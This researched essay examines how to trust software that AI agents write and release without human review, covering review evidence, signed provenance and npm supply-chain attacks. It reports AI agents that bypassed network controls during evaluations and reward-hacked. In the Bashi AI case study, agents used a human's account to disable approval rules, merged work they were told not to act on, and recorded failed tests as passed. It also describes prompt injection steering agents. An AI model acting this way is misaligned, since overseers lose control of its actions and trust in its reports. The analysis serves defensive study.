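# How to trust software that no human wrote or reviewed

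## What do people rely on when they use software they have not read?

Almost nobody who runs a program has read its code. Most users don't know how, and even programmers would never finish, since an ordinary phone runs on many millions of lines. People rely on software anyway, mostly because they believe that other people made it carefully. Someone who knew what the program was for wrote it, a colleague usually reviewed it, and a company or group of volunteers released it under their name.

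*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) uses "trust" for a person's decision to depend on a system and "trustworthiness" for the properties of the system that justify the decision. People can trust bad programs and distrust good ones whose workings they cannot see. They used to rely on knowing who wrote a program and that someone else had reviewed it, which was imperfect evidence that the program was trustworthy. AI systems that write, test and release code on their own are now removing both kinds of evidence.

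### From source code to a user's machine

A small library that unpacks zip archives can serve as an example. A library is code that does one job for other programs, so their makers don't have to write that code again. A zip archive is a single file that holds other files in compressed form. The library starts as source code, the text in a programming language that people and AI models read and edit. Its makers keep this text in a repository, which records every change with a date and a name. Each recorded change is called a commit.

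The library probably uses other people's code too, perhaps for the decompression itself, and that code may use still more. Programmers call these borrowed parts dependencies. A programmer who picks ten dependencies may end up with hundreds in the program, because each has its own.

A programmer who wants to change the library opens a pull request, a proposal that shows a colleague the difference between the old text and the new, called the "diff". If the colleague approves, someone merges the change into the project's main version. Many projects protect that version by having the hosting site refuse a merge until a reviewer approves it or an automatic check passes.

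Then comes the build, which turns source code into something a computer can run. In many languages the main step is compilation, in which a program called a compiler translates the source into machine instructions. The makers bundle the output into a package with a name and a version number and release it, usually by uploading it to a registry, a public catalogue from which other programmers' tools fetch packages by name. Source files, packages and executable programs are all artifacts, the general word for any file that software production yields. Finally, the developer of some app adds the library as a dependency, the app's own build takes the package in, and a user installs the app without ever learning that the library exists. (An online service has no installation on the user's side. Its operator deploys the new version, meaning that the operator starts it on the service's own servers.)

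A mistake or a malicious change can enter at any of these points, including the build machine and the registry. So someone who has read every line of the source code still does not know whether the file on the user's machine was built from that code.

### What authors and reviewers did

Requests for software are vague, and a human author filled the gaps with some idea of what the users wanted. For example, "unpack this archive" doesn't specify what should happen when the archive has a damaged part, or when a file of the same name already exists. The author also understood the finished code, and could explain a year later why an odd-looking line was there. Finally, users could hold the author responsible, because the author had a reputation and often an employer.

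The usual controls on code depend on people being available to answer questions about it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), who write from inside JFrog, a company that sells tools for storing and releasing software, describe these controls in *Agentic process evidence*. A commit names an author, a reviewer questions a colleague, and an auditor can later go back to the same people. When an AI's working session ends, nobody remains to ask. Existing legal frameworks similarly assume that someone looked at the work, according to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026).

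People can delegate part of an author's job to an AI that writes code, but understanding the code is harder to delegate. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that the AI fills gaps in a request by inferring what the person probably meant. It may also modify its own tests. The paper cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents improved people's performance on a first task but reduced their comprehension of the code. Most of that improvement was gone when people later had to extend the program without the agent.

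Software engineers have formally reviewed code since 1976, when Michael Fagan described code inspections at IBM. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) gives the goals that researchers now usually list: finding defects, enforcing a common style, passing knowledge between colleagues, and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. Monperrus argues that AI agents can meet all of these goals more cheaply than people can. People disagree about how well human reviewers ever met them.

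That list omits protection against sabotage, which matters a good deal for trust. Where a project requires a second person's approval, a corrupt programmer, or a thief using a programmer's account, cannot change the program without recruiting or fooling the reviewer. This requirement has some value even if reviewers miss most bugs, because an attacker cannot know in advance which changes a reviewer will read closely. Review also records who approved each change. Monperrus wants to end mandatory human review for routine changes, but would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. An organisation that finds another way to catch errors may therefore still need a person to approve some changes and answer for them.

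### How much code AI now writes

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little or no human direction. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of autonomy by what a person still approves. With autocomplete, a person accepts each suggestion before it enters the file. A tool-using agent runs commands and installs packages while someone supervises and approves the risky steps. An autonomous agent works alone until it has a finished pull request or a running app, and by then a flaw may already have reached shared systems. At the highest level, the agent starts maintenance work by itself, and people approve only its policies and the exceptions to them. One product can operate at several of these levels, depending on how its user sets it up.

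At some companies, AI agents now write most of the code. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, that the company's model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. The prospectus does not define a contribution or give the share of AI-written code that goes into use without human changes. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April, with engineers approving it, and that nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole. The share of code that AI writes can therefore differ from the share that no person reads, though at a few firms they are the same. The rules at the security company StrongDM, set out in McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), forbid people to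 write or review code.

People who still review code have noticed that their old grounds for approving a change don't suit AI-written code well. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), respondents reported that they decide whether a change is safe to approve on a different basis when they believe an AI wrote it.

### What a trust primitive consists of

Aleti and colleagues propose that developers stop trying to inspect everything an agent produces and instead judge whether there is enough evidence to rely on it. That requires mechanisms for producing such evidence. A trust primitive is a basic mechanism of this kind that lets someone rely on a stated claim about software by checking evidence instead of believing the maker. It has four parts: the claim, the evidence for it, the check that connects them, and the assumptions that remain after the check succeeds.

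The checksum that many websites print next to a download is a familiar case. It is a short value computed from the file's contents, usually with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits, normally written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single character in the file changes about half of those bits, in a pattern that nobody can predict without doing the computation.

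The claim is only that the file on the user's disk is bit for bit the file for which the maker published the SHA-256 value. The published value is the evidence. To check the claim, the user runs SHA-256 on the downloaded file and compares the result with the published value, which takes seconds at most.

A user who checks a file against its published SHA-256 value still relies on several assumptions. The safest is that nobody can find a second file that matches the value of a given one. Some files must share a value, since there are more possible files than the 2^256 possible values. But finding a match for a given file by blind trial would take around 2^256 attempts, and nobody knows a shortcut that would make the search feasible on any computer. A weaker assumption is that the published value came from the maker. If it is on the same web page as the download, an intruder who can replace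 the file can also replace the value, and the intruder's file will pass the check. The user also assumes that the program doing the comparison works properly.

Security engineers call the components in that leftover part the trusted computing base of a guarantee. It is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold and that the guarantee does not itself check. For the checksum, it includes the hashing program, the operating system and processor it runs on, and the browser and connection that delivered the published value. A fault in any of them could make a false match look real. The base is never empty, so the practical aim is to make it small enough for people to examine. A SHA-256 program has a few hundred lines of code that many people have read, but the operating system beneath it has millions.

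The trusted computing base of a check can depend on where the check runs. Companies commonly try to control coding agents with files of written rules, hooks that refuse certain actions, and lists of permitted models. Kainan and Hershman observe that all of these operate within the agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and that the harness is within the agent's reach. The agent's good behaviour then becomes part of the trusted computing base of the controls on that agent. Kainan and Hershman would instead accept or reject changes on the platform that merges, builds and releases the software.

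The wording of a claim needs as much scrutiny as its assumptions. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file and that anyone can check. Kainan and Hershman note that a valid signature on a record establishes who produced it and that nobody has altered it since. The record may still be false or leave out an important fact.

### Error and sabotage

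Software fails because someone made an honest mistake or because someone wanted it to fail, and a safeguard that works well against one can be useless against the other. The zip format, for example, stores a 32-bit checksum called CRC-32 with each compressed file, and the unpacking program recomputes it to detect damage. The check misses random damage about once in 4.3 billion (2^32) cases. It gives no protection against deliberate changes, because anyone can use simple arithmetic to adjust four bytes of a file so that it produces whatever checksum they like.

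Testing has the same weakness. If a bug appears on one input in a thousand, a tester who tries 5,000 random inputs has less than a one in a hundred chance of missing it (0.999^5000). But if a saboteur writes code that misbehaves only when the archive contains one particular 64-bit number, a billion random tests have only about a one in 18 billion chance of including that number. The saboteur can choose a trigger this rare in order to evade the tests.

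A signature may let users detect an impostor's package immediately, but it doesn't protect them from bugs, because an honest maker can sign code that contains mistakes.

Coding agents make the distinction between the two less clear. An outsider can make an agent sabotage code through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read, such as a dependency's documentation. According to Kainan and Hershman, this can change the outcome without leaving a trace in the diff. An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. Kainan and Hershman describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models, during internal security evaluations, bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI attributed this partly to reward hacking, in which a model scores well by means its designers did not intend.

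An agent that weakens a test to pass it may mean no harm, but the resulting fault is still fitted to the check, as a saboteur's would be. The calculation about 5,000 random inputs therefore no longer applies. The choice of mechanism should probably depend less on the motive behind a fault than on whether the fault could have been shaped to get past the mechanism.

### Four questions about the zip library

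Suppose a coding agent wrote, tested and released the zip library, and no person has read its code. The developer of an email app wants to use the library to open zip attachments, including ones from strangers.

Unpacking an archive carries two well-known dangers. An archive stores a name for each file inside it, and a name may contain the characters "../", which mean "go up one folder". A library that doesn't check for these characters can write the file outside the folder the user chose, perhaps over a program that runs whenever the computer starts. The other danger is the size of the unpacked files. The compression method in most zip files can shrink a long run of identical bytes about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte archive may unpack to 10 gigabytes and fill the disk. Either flaw could be accidental or deliberate, and the code might look exactly the same in both cases.

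Any mechanism that is supposed to stand in for an author and a reviewer should help the developer answer four questions about the software. Who made it? Is the installed file the one that somebody built and tested from the published source? Does it do what is wanted? What happens if it does not?

A matching SHA-256 value partly answers the second question, by showing that the package did not change between publication and arrival. It doesn't show whether the library follows "../" in a file path.

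Engineers have long split the question of whether the library does what is wanted into verification, whether they built the system correctly, and validation, whether they built the right system. An agent could follow its instructions and still produce a dangerous library if the instructions never mentioned file names that lead out of the folder. What happens if the library fails depends partly on how much damage a bad copy can do before something stops it, and partly on who has to pay. Stanford Law School describes it as unsettled whether that would be the engineers who designed the process, the AI provider whose model generated the code, or the company that sold the product.

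## How well did human review work, and where has it stopped?

Anything that replaces human reviewers should do at least as well as they did. Researchers have measured fairly well how many bugs reviewers find, but know much less about whether reviewers deter saboteurs, or whether a team that stops reviewing its code also stops understanding it.

### How many bugs reviewers find

Many of the standard figures come from Capers Jones, a consultant who began working on software defects at IBM in the 1970s. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, Jones (2011) measures the defects a team finds before release as a share of those defects plus the ones customers report in the first 90 days afterwards. If a team found 90 defects and customers reported 10, the team would score 90%. For single activities, he gives averages of 85% for formal code inspections, 50% for informal peer reviews and 40% for automated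 unit tests, which run small parts of a program separately.

In a formal inspection, several people with assigned roles go through the code at a meeting. Most teams now use the lighter pull-request review described earlier, so Jones's figure of 35% to 60% for informal reviews is probably the fairer baseline.

The exact percentages aren't reliable. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) cites 2008 research by Jones in which formal inspections found 60–65% of defects and most forms of testing found around 30%. But in both sets of figures, inspection finds about twice as many defects as testing.

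Even a review that finds only half the defects helps a lot, because the effects of successive checks multiply. In Jones's example, four rounds of testing find 38%, 40%, 35% and 42% of the defects that reach them, and together let through about 14% (0.62 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.58). An informal review beforehand would cut that to 7%, and a formal inspection to about 2%. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that repairs add no new defects and that defects that survive one check are no harder to find in the next.

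Bavota and Russo (2015) mention supporting evidence from real projects. Parts of a program where people had reviewed a larger share of the changes tended to need fewer fixes after release. This is only a correlation, and those parts may have had better programmers.

### What reviewers comment on

Most code review comments are not about bugs. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird reported in 2013 that programmers and managers at Microsoft gave finding bugs as their main reason for reviewing code. But of the 570 review comments the two researchers sorted, only about one in seven concerned a bug, and those were mostly simple logic errors. Suggestions for improving the code in other ways, such as making it more readable, were twice as common.

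Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues studied code review at Google in 2018 and found that the company had introduced it mainly so that programmers would write code their colleagues could understand. Review also turned out later to offer some protection against sabotage. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) likewise reports that most of the problems people fix during review concern how easily others can maintain and extend the code.

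Review comments about readability may still prevent bugs, because the next person to change the code is less likely to misunderstand it. But nobody can count the bugs that a clearer variable name prevented, so figures like Jones's don't include them.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, is probably the best-known honest mistake that reviewers missed. OpenSSL is a free library that a large share of the world's web servers used to encrypt connections. At the end of 2011 the project accepted a new feature that lets a computer check whether the one at the other end is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and a number giving the message's length, and the second sends the message back.

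The new code never compared the stated length of the data with its real length. An attacker could send a single byte and give its length as 65,535. The server would then send back that byte and the next 65,534 bytes in its memory, which might include other users' passwords or the server's secret key. Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the feature, later said that he had forgotten the check and that his reviewer apparently hadn't noticed it was missing.

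OpenSSL released the code in March 2012, and anyone could read it. The flaw became public only in April 2014, after Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently. Jones's method would have missed it because nobody reported it within 90 days.

Mehta found the flaw while auditing OpenSSL's code, so a careful reader could see it. But the original reviewer would have had to notice a missing line, which is harder than noticing a wrong one. A zip library that doesn't check file names for "../" has the same kind of flaw. If a person had reviewed that library, the developer of the email app would know that someone had about an even chance of noticing the missing check, going by Jones's rate for informal reviews.

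### How people review code that they think an AI wrote

People often trust automated systems too much. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) describes research from several other fields in which people who received a machine's recommendations were more likely to accept wrong ones and to miss what the machine had left out. Programmers in 2026 mostly say that they distrust AI-written code, but it is less clear that their distrust makes them better at reviewing it.

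*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but in two of each participant's four files, the researchers labelled one or two passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. They rotated the labels so that only some participants saw a given passage labelled.

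Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages. On a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to review, the label added about 5 seconds. On a more complex passage of 25 lines, it added 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. It made no real difference on very short passages. The labelled passages were also highlighted, which may explain some of the extra time.

However, the label did not change how far participants' eyes jumped as they read. People make shorter jumps when they read closely, so the participants seem to have spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more closely. Many still said they had reviewed it more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure how many people found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

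In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) checked whether reviewers made the right decision. They asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed change attributed either to a person or to an AI. The attribution had no statistically supported effect, but participants accepted incorrect changes more often when the code was complex. If agents write more complicated code than people do, reviewers will probably let more mistakes through, even if they are suspicious of AI.

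For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 239 practitioners from 31 countries answered the same questions about pull requests by human programmers and by AI. About 65% said that they begin with less trust in the AI-written ones. They also described different ways of checking them:

| What respondents said they do | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
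| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stop reviewing because it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents run or inspect tests more often for AI-written changes, but rely less on those tests when deciding whether to approve the change. These two habits are consistent, because an agent that misunderstood the task may have built the same misunderstanding into its tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers about changes that had already passed all automatic checks. When a change was meant to tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept it without further explanation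 if AI rather than a person had written it, and 21 were more willing.

Both surveys always asked about human-written code first, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Both also relied on self-reports, which may be inaccurate, since participants in the eye-tracking experiment described their own reading inaccurately. If the answers are roughly right, reviewers of AI-written code now depend more on working through the code themselves, which takes a lot of time.

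### Where reviewers have fallen behind

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) points out that review used to keep pace with writing because experienced programmers could read code faster than junior ones wrote it. An agent can now write a thousand lines faster than a person can read a paragraph.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of the respondents who compared the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Code authors who could not explain or justify their own changes had become more common according to 49% of respondents, and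 rarer according to 26%. One interviewee complained that colleagues in a rush wanted an approval rather than a review.

AI tools help reviewers in some ways. In the same survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards larger matters such as design and intent, and some interviewees explained that AI now clears up small problems first. But respondents who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy review loads lead people to adopt the tools, which would hide any benefit. Only about 9% of the people they invited responded, and all worked at one company.

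LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits if people believe that human reviewers are overwhelmed. Among respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...*). Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

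In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so many organisations must use both. But a manual review can be superficial. 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check whether it runs and passes the tests.

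Records of actual reviews show a similar decline, though they also come from a company with a product to sell. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* examined 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 repositories. It found that 62% of approvals contained no words, and that this share had risen by 8.5 percentage points in the same repositories since 2022. Over the same period, the typical pull request grew from 85 lines to 124. Someone who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, but 509 approvals came faster than anyone could have read the diff. About a third of the pull requests in team repositories had no approval from anyone.

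Some companies have openly stopped reviewing part of their code. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. Other companies have promised their customers that a person will look at every change. At Honeycomb, which makes software monitoring tools, the controls for a security audit require this. LeadDev reports that pull requests there roughly doubled in a year while the number of engineers grew by about 40%, leaving a large backlog. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the company, warned that people who review code all day get tired and start approving everything. Changes could then pass the required review without anyone reading them.

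### What is lost when nobody reviews

There are good reasons not to treat a reviewer's approval as proof that a program works. Reviewers at Microsoft mostly commented on things other than bugs, Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years, and many approvals today are probably a formality. But this history doesn't show that review was always weak or that little is lost without it.

But weak review can still catch many defects. If Jones's figures are roughly right, a team that drops informal review and changes nothing else will release about twice as many defects. To match informal review, a replacement has to find about half of the defects in the code. It also has to find defects that the team's tests miss. The argument that dropping review loses little is much stronger for teams whose reviewers had already stopped reading the code.

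Other people think review was mainly valuable for things that defect counts don't measure, such as keeping a team familiar with its code. The evidence on this is mixed. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% agreed that their exchanges with code authors now feel less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. But respondents were split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase, with 43% saying it had and 38% saying it had not. Caulo, Lin and colleagues, in *Knowledge Transfer in Modern Code Review*, noted that programmers commonly name teaching as a goal of review, but nobody had used project records to test whether they learn from it.

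Reviewers also gave users somebody to hold responsible. LeadDev asked survey respondents who they would hold accountable for how a change behaves when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The person who requested the change was chosen by 48%, and the person who approved it by 14%. So people still want a human to answer for the code, but they disagree about which one. None of these surveys tested whether naming someone makes software safer.

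Deterrence is the hardest benefit of review to measure, because a saboteur who gives up for fear of being noticed leaves no record. Researchers can study only attempts that were discovered, such as the xz backdoor of 2024, whose author first spent years becoming a trusted maintainer. This case might mean review is easy to get around, or that it forces attackers to prepare for years.

Nobody has measured what share of bugs human reviewers find in agent-written code during everyday work, or how many more bugs reach users when no person reviews the code. Companies could work this out from their own records, but only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach released software.

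## Can a signed record of origin replace a known author?

When no person wrote a program, a user can still ask where the file came from. A record of its origin, which programmers call provenance, states which source, build process and identity the file came from. The maker's name on a registry page is weak provenance, because anyone who steals the account's password can publish under that name. Engineers have built systems that make provenance much harder to forge.

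### How a file gets its record

The build machine runs SHA-256 on the finished package and puts the result in an attestation, a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact. In the common in-toto format, an attestation has a subject, which gives the artifact's name and hash so that nobody can attach the statement to a different file. It also has a predicate, which holds the claims about the artifact, and a label for the kind of predicate. In build provenance, the predicate records the repository and commit, the build platform, and the instructions and settings the platform used. Other predicates can hold test results or the details of a code review.

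Users also need to know whose key signed the attestation. Maintainers used to keep one secret key for years, and thieves sometimes got hold of it. Sigstore, a free signing service, uses keys that last only minutes. For a package built on GitHub, it works like this:

1. GitHub gives the build job an identity token, a short signed message that names the repository and the workflow, which is the file of instructions the job is following.
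2. The job creates a new secret key and a matching public key. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, the part of Sigstore that issues certificates.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate tying the public key to that repository and workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
4. The job signs the attestation and discards the secret key.
5. The signature and certificate go into Rekor, Sigstore's public log.

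A user's software can then check that the hash matches the file, that the signature fits the key in the certificate, that the certificate names the expected workflow, and that the job signed before the certificate expired.

The log prevents people from secretly using an identity if users' software rejects any signature without a log entry. A thief who signs in a project's name then has to leave an entry that the project can find.

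Rekor keeps its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes every entry, hashes those values together in pairs, and repeats this until only one value, the root, remains. Altering any entry would change the root. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each layer, and the user's software recomputes the path up to the root. Each layer has half as many values as the one below, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes (2^30 is roughly 1.07 billion), which take up less than a kilobyte.

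A dishonest log operator could still show one root to a victim and another to everyone else. Independent witnesses can catch this by comparing the roots they receive and checking that each new tree contains all of the old one. But maintainers who never check the log won't notice a thief's entry.

### What the record guarantees

Some records deserve more confidence than others. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry standard for grading them. The current version, 1.2, has separate levels for builds and for source code. SLSA's *Build* levels start at 0, which demands nothing, and go up to 3:

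| Build level | What it demands | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record itself | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A platform that stops builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

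Forging a Level 1 record is trivial. At Level 2 it takes a deliberate attack, which may still be easy, and at Level 3 it requires exploiting a flaw that is beyond most attackers' abilities.

If all the checks succeed, the user knows which identity and process produced the file, but learns nothing about what the file does. SLSA explicitly does not cover code quality or the producer's intentions. The guarantee also depends on a large trusted computing base, which includes GitHub's identity service, the build machines and Fulcio.

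The developer of the email app could use the zip library's provenance record to confirm that the package came from the library's own repository through its usual release workflow. The record would be equally valid if the library followed "../" in a file's path out of the user's folder.

### Hijacked accounts and hijacked builds

Two attacks in 2026 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, show where provenance could and could not help. On 31 March, someone hijacked the account of a maintainer of axios, a library that Datadog Security Labs puts at over 100 million downloads a week. The attacker published two versions that installed a remote-control program on users' machines. Both versions stayed available for about three hours.

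The latest genuine release had come through trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a package when an approved workflow presents its identity token. The attacker published the malicious versions directly from the hijacked account, without provenance. VentureBeat points out that npm had no rule for rejecting a release without provenance from a project whose earlier releases had included it. An automated scanner flagged the malware within six minutes, but the first infections came after 89 seconds.

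A simple comparison with the previous release would therefore have stopped the axios attack. There seems to be no published case of such a check stopping an attack. This is only weak evidence that the checks don't work, since few installers run them and rejected packages are rarely reported.

The second attack was on TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites, and the malicious packages it produced had valid provenance. SLSA (2026) describes three steps. First, the attacker proposed a change from an outside copy of the repository, and a badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code with the project's privileges. Second, this code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that different workflows share. Third, when the real release workflow loaded the cache, the attacker's code read the identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish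 the malicious packages.

The attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes on 11 May. The attestations for these versions correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. Unit 42, a security research group, calls these the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. The malware stole passwords and keys from anyone who installed it, and used them to infect other packages the victims maintained.

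Some reports said the packages met Build Level 3. According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and a Level 3 platform would have blocked the shared cache that the attacker needed. Level 3 would not help if an attacker got malicious code into the repository, because the platform would build and sign that code.

TanStack learned of the attack from outsiders, who noticed it within about 20 minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the malware accidentally broke the project's tests, and that without this mistake the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The workflow runs that published the packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would also have caught them.

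More such attacks followed. In June, attackers hijacked a build process at Red Hat and released 32 malicious packages with valid attestations, according to Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026). Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) counted ten malicious versions of one tool in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another case in September. In October, Adebayo's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (2026) described a flaw in trusted publishing itself that exposed more than 1,500 packages to attack.

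The programming newsletter Adventures in Nodeland argues that provenance is "worse than useless" once an attacker has taken over a maintainer's identity, because it makes a malicious package look credible. That is true for users who take a valid signature as a sign of safe code. But the claim is too strong in general, because the axios attacker had a maintainer's account and still could not produce the usual provenance. The newsletter recommends waiting before installing new releases. A one-day wait would have avoided both the axios and the TanStack malware, though it would also delay urgent security fixes.

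### What an identity means when the author is an agent

All these records name an account or a workflow, and users tend to assume that a person is behind it. SLSA's *Source* levels partly depend on that assumption. Level 1 requires a system that tracks versions of the code. Level 2 adds a permanent history with signed records of who changed what, and Level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules. Level 4 requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to every change to a protected branch (a version of the code that only approved changes may enter).

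An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from this rule, provided that no single person can alter the robot's identity or code. A coding agent might technically meet that condition, but an outsider can still change its behaviour through prompt injection without touching its code.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines what happened to a two-person rule at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Manji is its technical lead and works with two engineers. The company was preparing for an audit of its security controls and wanted to show that someone other than the author had approved every change. At the time, Manji was running many sessions of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in parallel. The agents had no GitHub accounts of their own, so they used people's accounts to propose, approve and merge changes.

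Manji compared GitHub's records of 786 merged pull requests with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. From 3 October, GitHub consistently required every change to the main branch to have a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 changes merged there over the next two weeks met this rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account, which GitHub recorded as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on them.

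Manji had made the decisions on some of these 71 changes and let an agent pass them on, and had left others to agents with instructions to review critically. Nobody recorded which were which, so nobody can now find out. The other 192 changes were approved from engineers' accounts, but one engineer explained that AI agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review before the engineer checked their findings.

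Manji's account could also change the rules, and the agents used it to do so. On 29 September, an agent ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during an emergency security repair, scripts suspended the rule during individual merges. One of these scripts recorded four changes as having passed their tests, although three had failed and testing of the fourth had not started.

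On 14 October, an agent merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds. When it merged six of them, their approvals were for outdated versions, and their tests didn't start until about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. This broke no rule, because the agent had merged them into working branches that GitHub was not protecting. An engineer later approved the combined change, which passed its test before entering the main branch.

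Written instructions were a poor substitute for technical limits. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji's team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but only three were fully enforced by a technical mechanism.

The 27% comes from one small company where Manji directed the agents under study, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. But at a company of any size, if agents share people's accounts, an approval shows only that someone or something with access to the account submitted it.

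Manji proposes giving each agent role its own account and requiring approval from code owners, all of whom must be people. Agents could still comment, but their approvals would not count, and only people could change the rules. A person's decision would have to arrive through a channel that no agent can use, since otherwise an agent could write the record of that decision. Bashi AI had not adopted these measures three days after the study ended, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

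### Recording the model and the prompt

A record could also name the model that wrote each change and include the prompt it received. Existing specifications allow this, because anyone can define a new kind of in-toto predicate and SLSA leaves the format of source records open. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published a draft format called Agent Trace that links lines of code to a model and a conversation.

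The model's name would be most useful after something went wrong. If researchers found that a model often writes code that fails to check file names in archives, users could look up which libraries it had written, since those might have the same flaw. The name would be weaker evidence about any single library, because the same model can write both good and bad code.

The prompt would show the developer of the email app whether anyone had asked for protection against "../". If nobody had, the developer would know to test for it, though the agent might have got it wrong even if somebody had asked. Nobody could confirm the record by giving the model the same prompt again, since models often produce different code each time.

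A prompt also leaves out whatever else the agent read while working, which could include a prompt injection. A full transcript would include that material, but companies may not want to publish transcripts that contain their secrets. Claude Code also deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, which limited how far back Manji could look.

The record would also have to come from something the agent doesn't control. At Bashi AI, 428 of the 657 pull requests that Manji linked to agents carried no marker of an agent's involvement. Markers can also be false, as when the malware from the TanStack attack disguised its own commits as the work of Claude. A signature from the company that runs the model could establish that the model produced a particular text, but somebody would still have to show that the same text entered the repository.

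### Whether anyone checks

Signed records protect only users whose software checks them, and AI agents now install many packages themselves. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether these agents look at the evidence first. Before the experiment, Shan deposited the hypothesis and analysis plan in a timestamped archive, which makes it hard to choose an analysis afterwards to suit the results. The archive was closed to readers until the paper came out.

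Shan made nine versions of each of six real research programs. One version had nothing added, while others included a signed release, a build attestation, a list of components, a statement of the project's official channels, or all four. In two versions, the signature or attestation came from the wrong identity, as it might after a hijacking. Three AI models then had to install the software in isolated containers, and Shan scored the logs of their actions rather than the models' own accounts.

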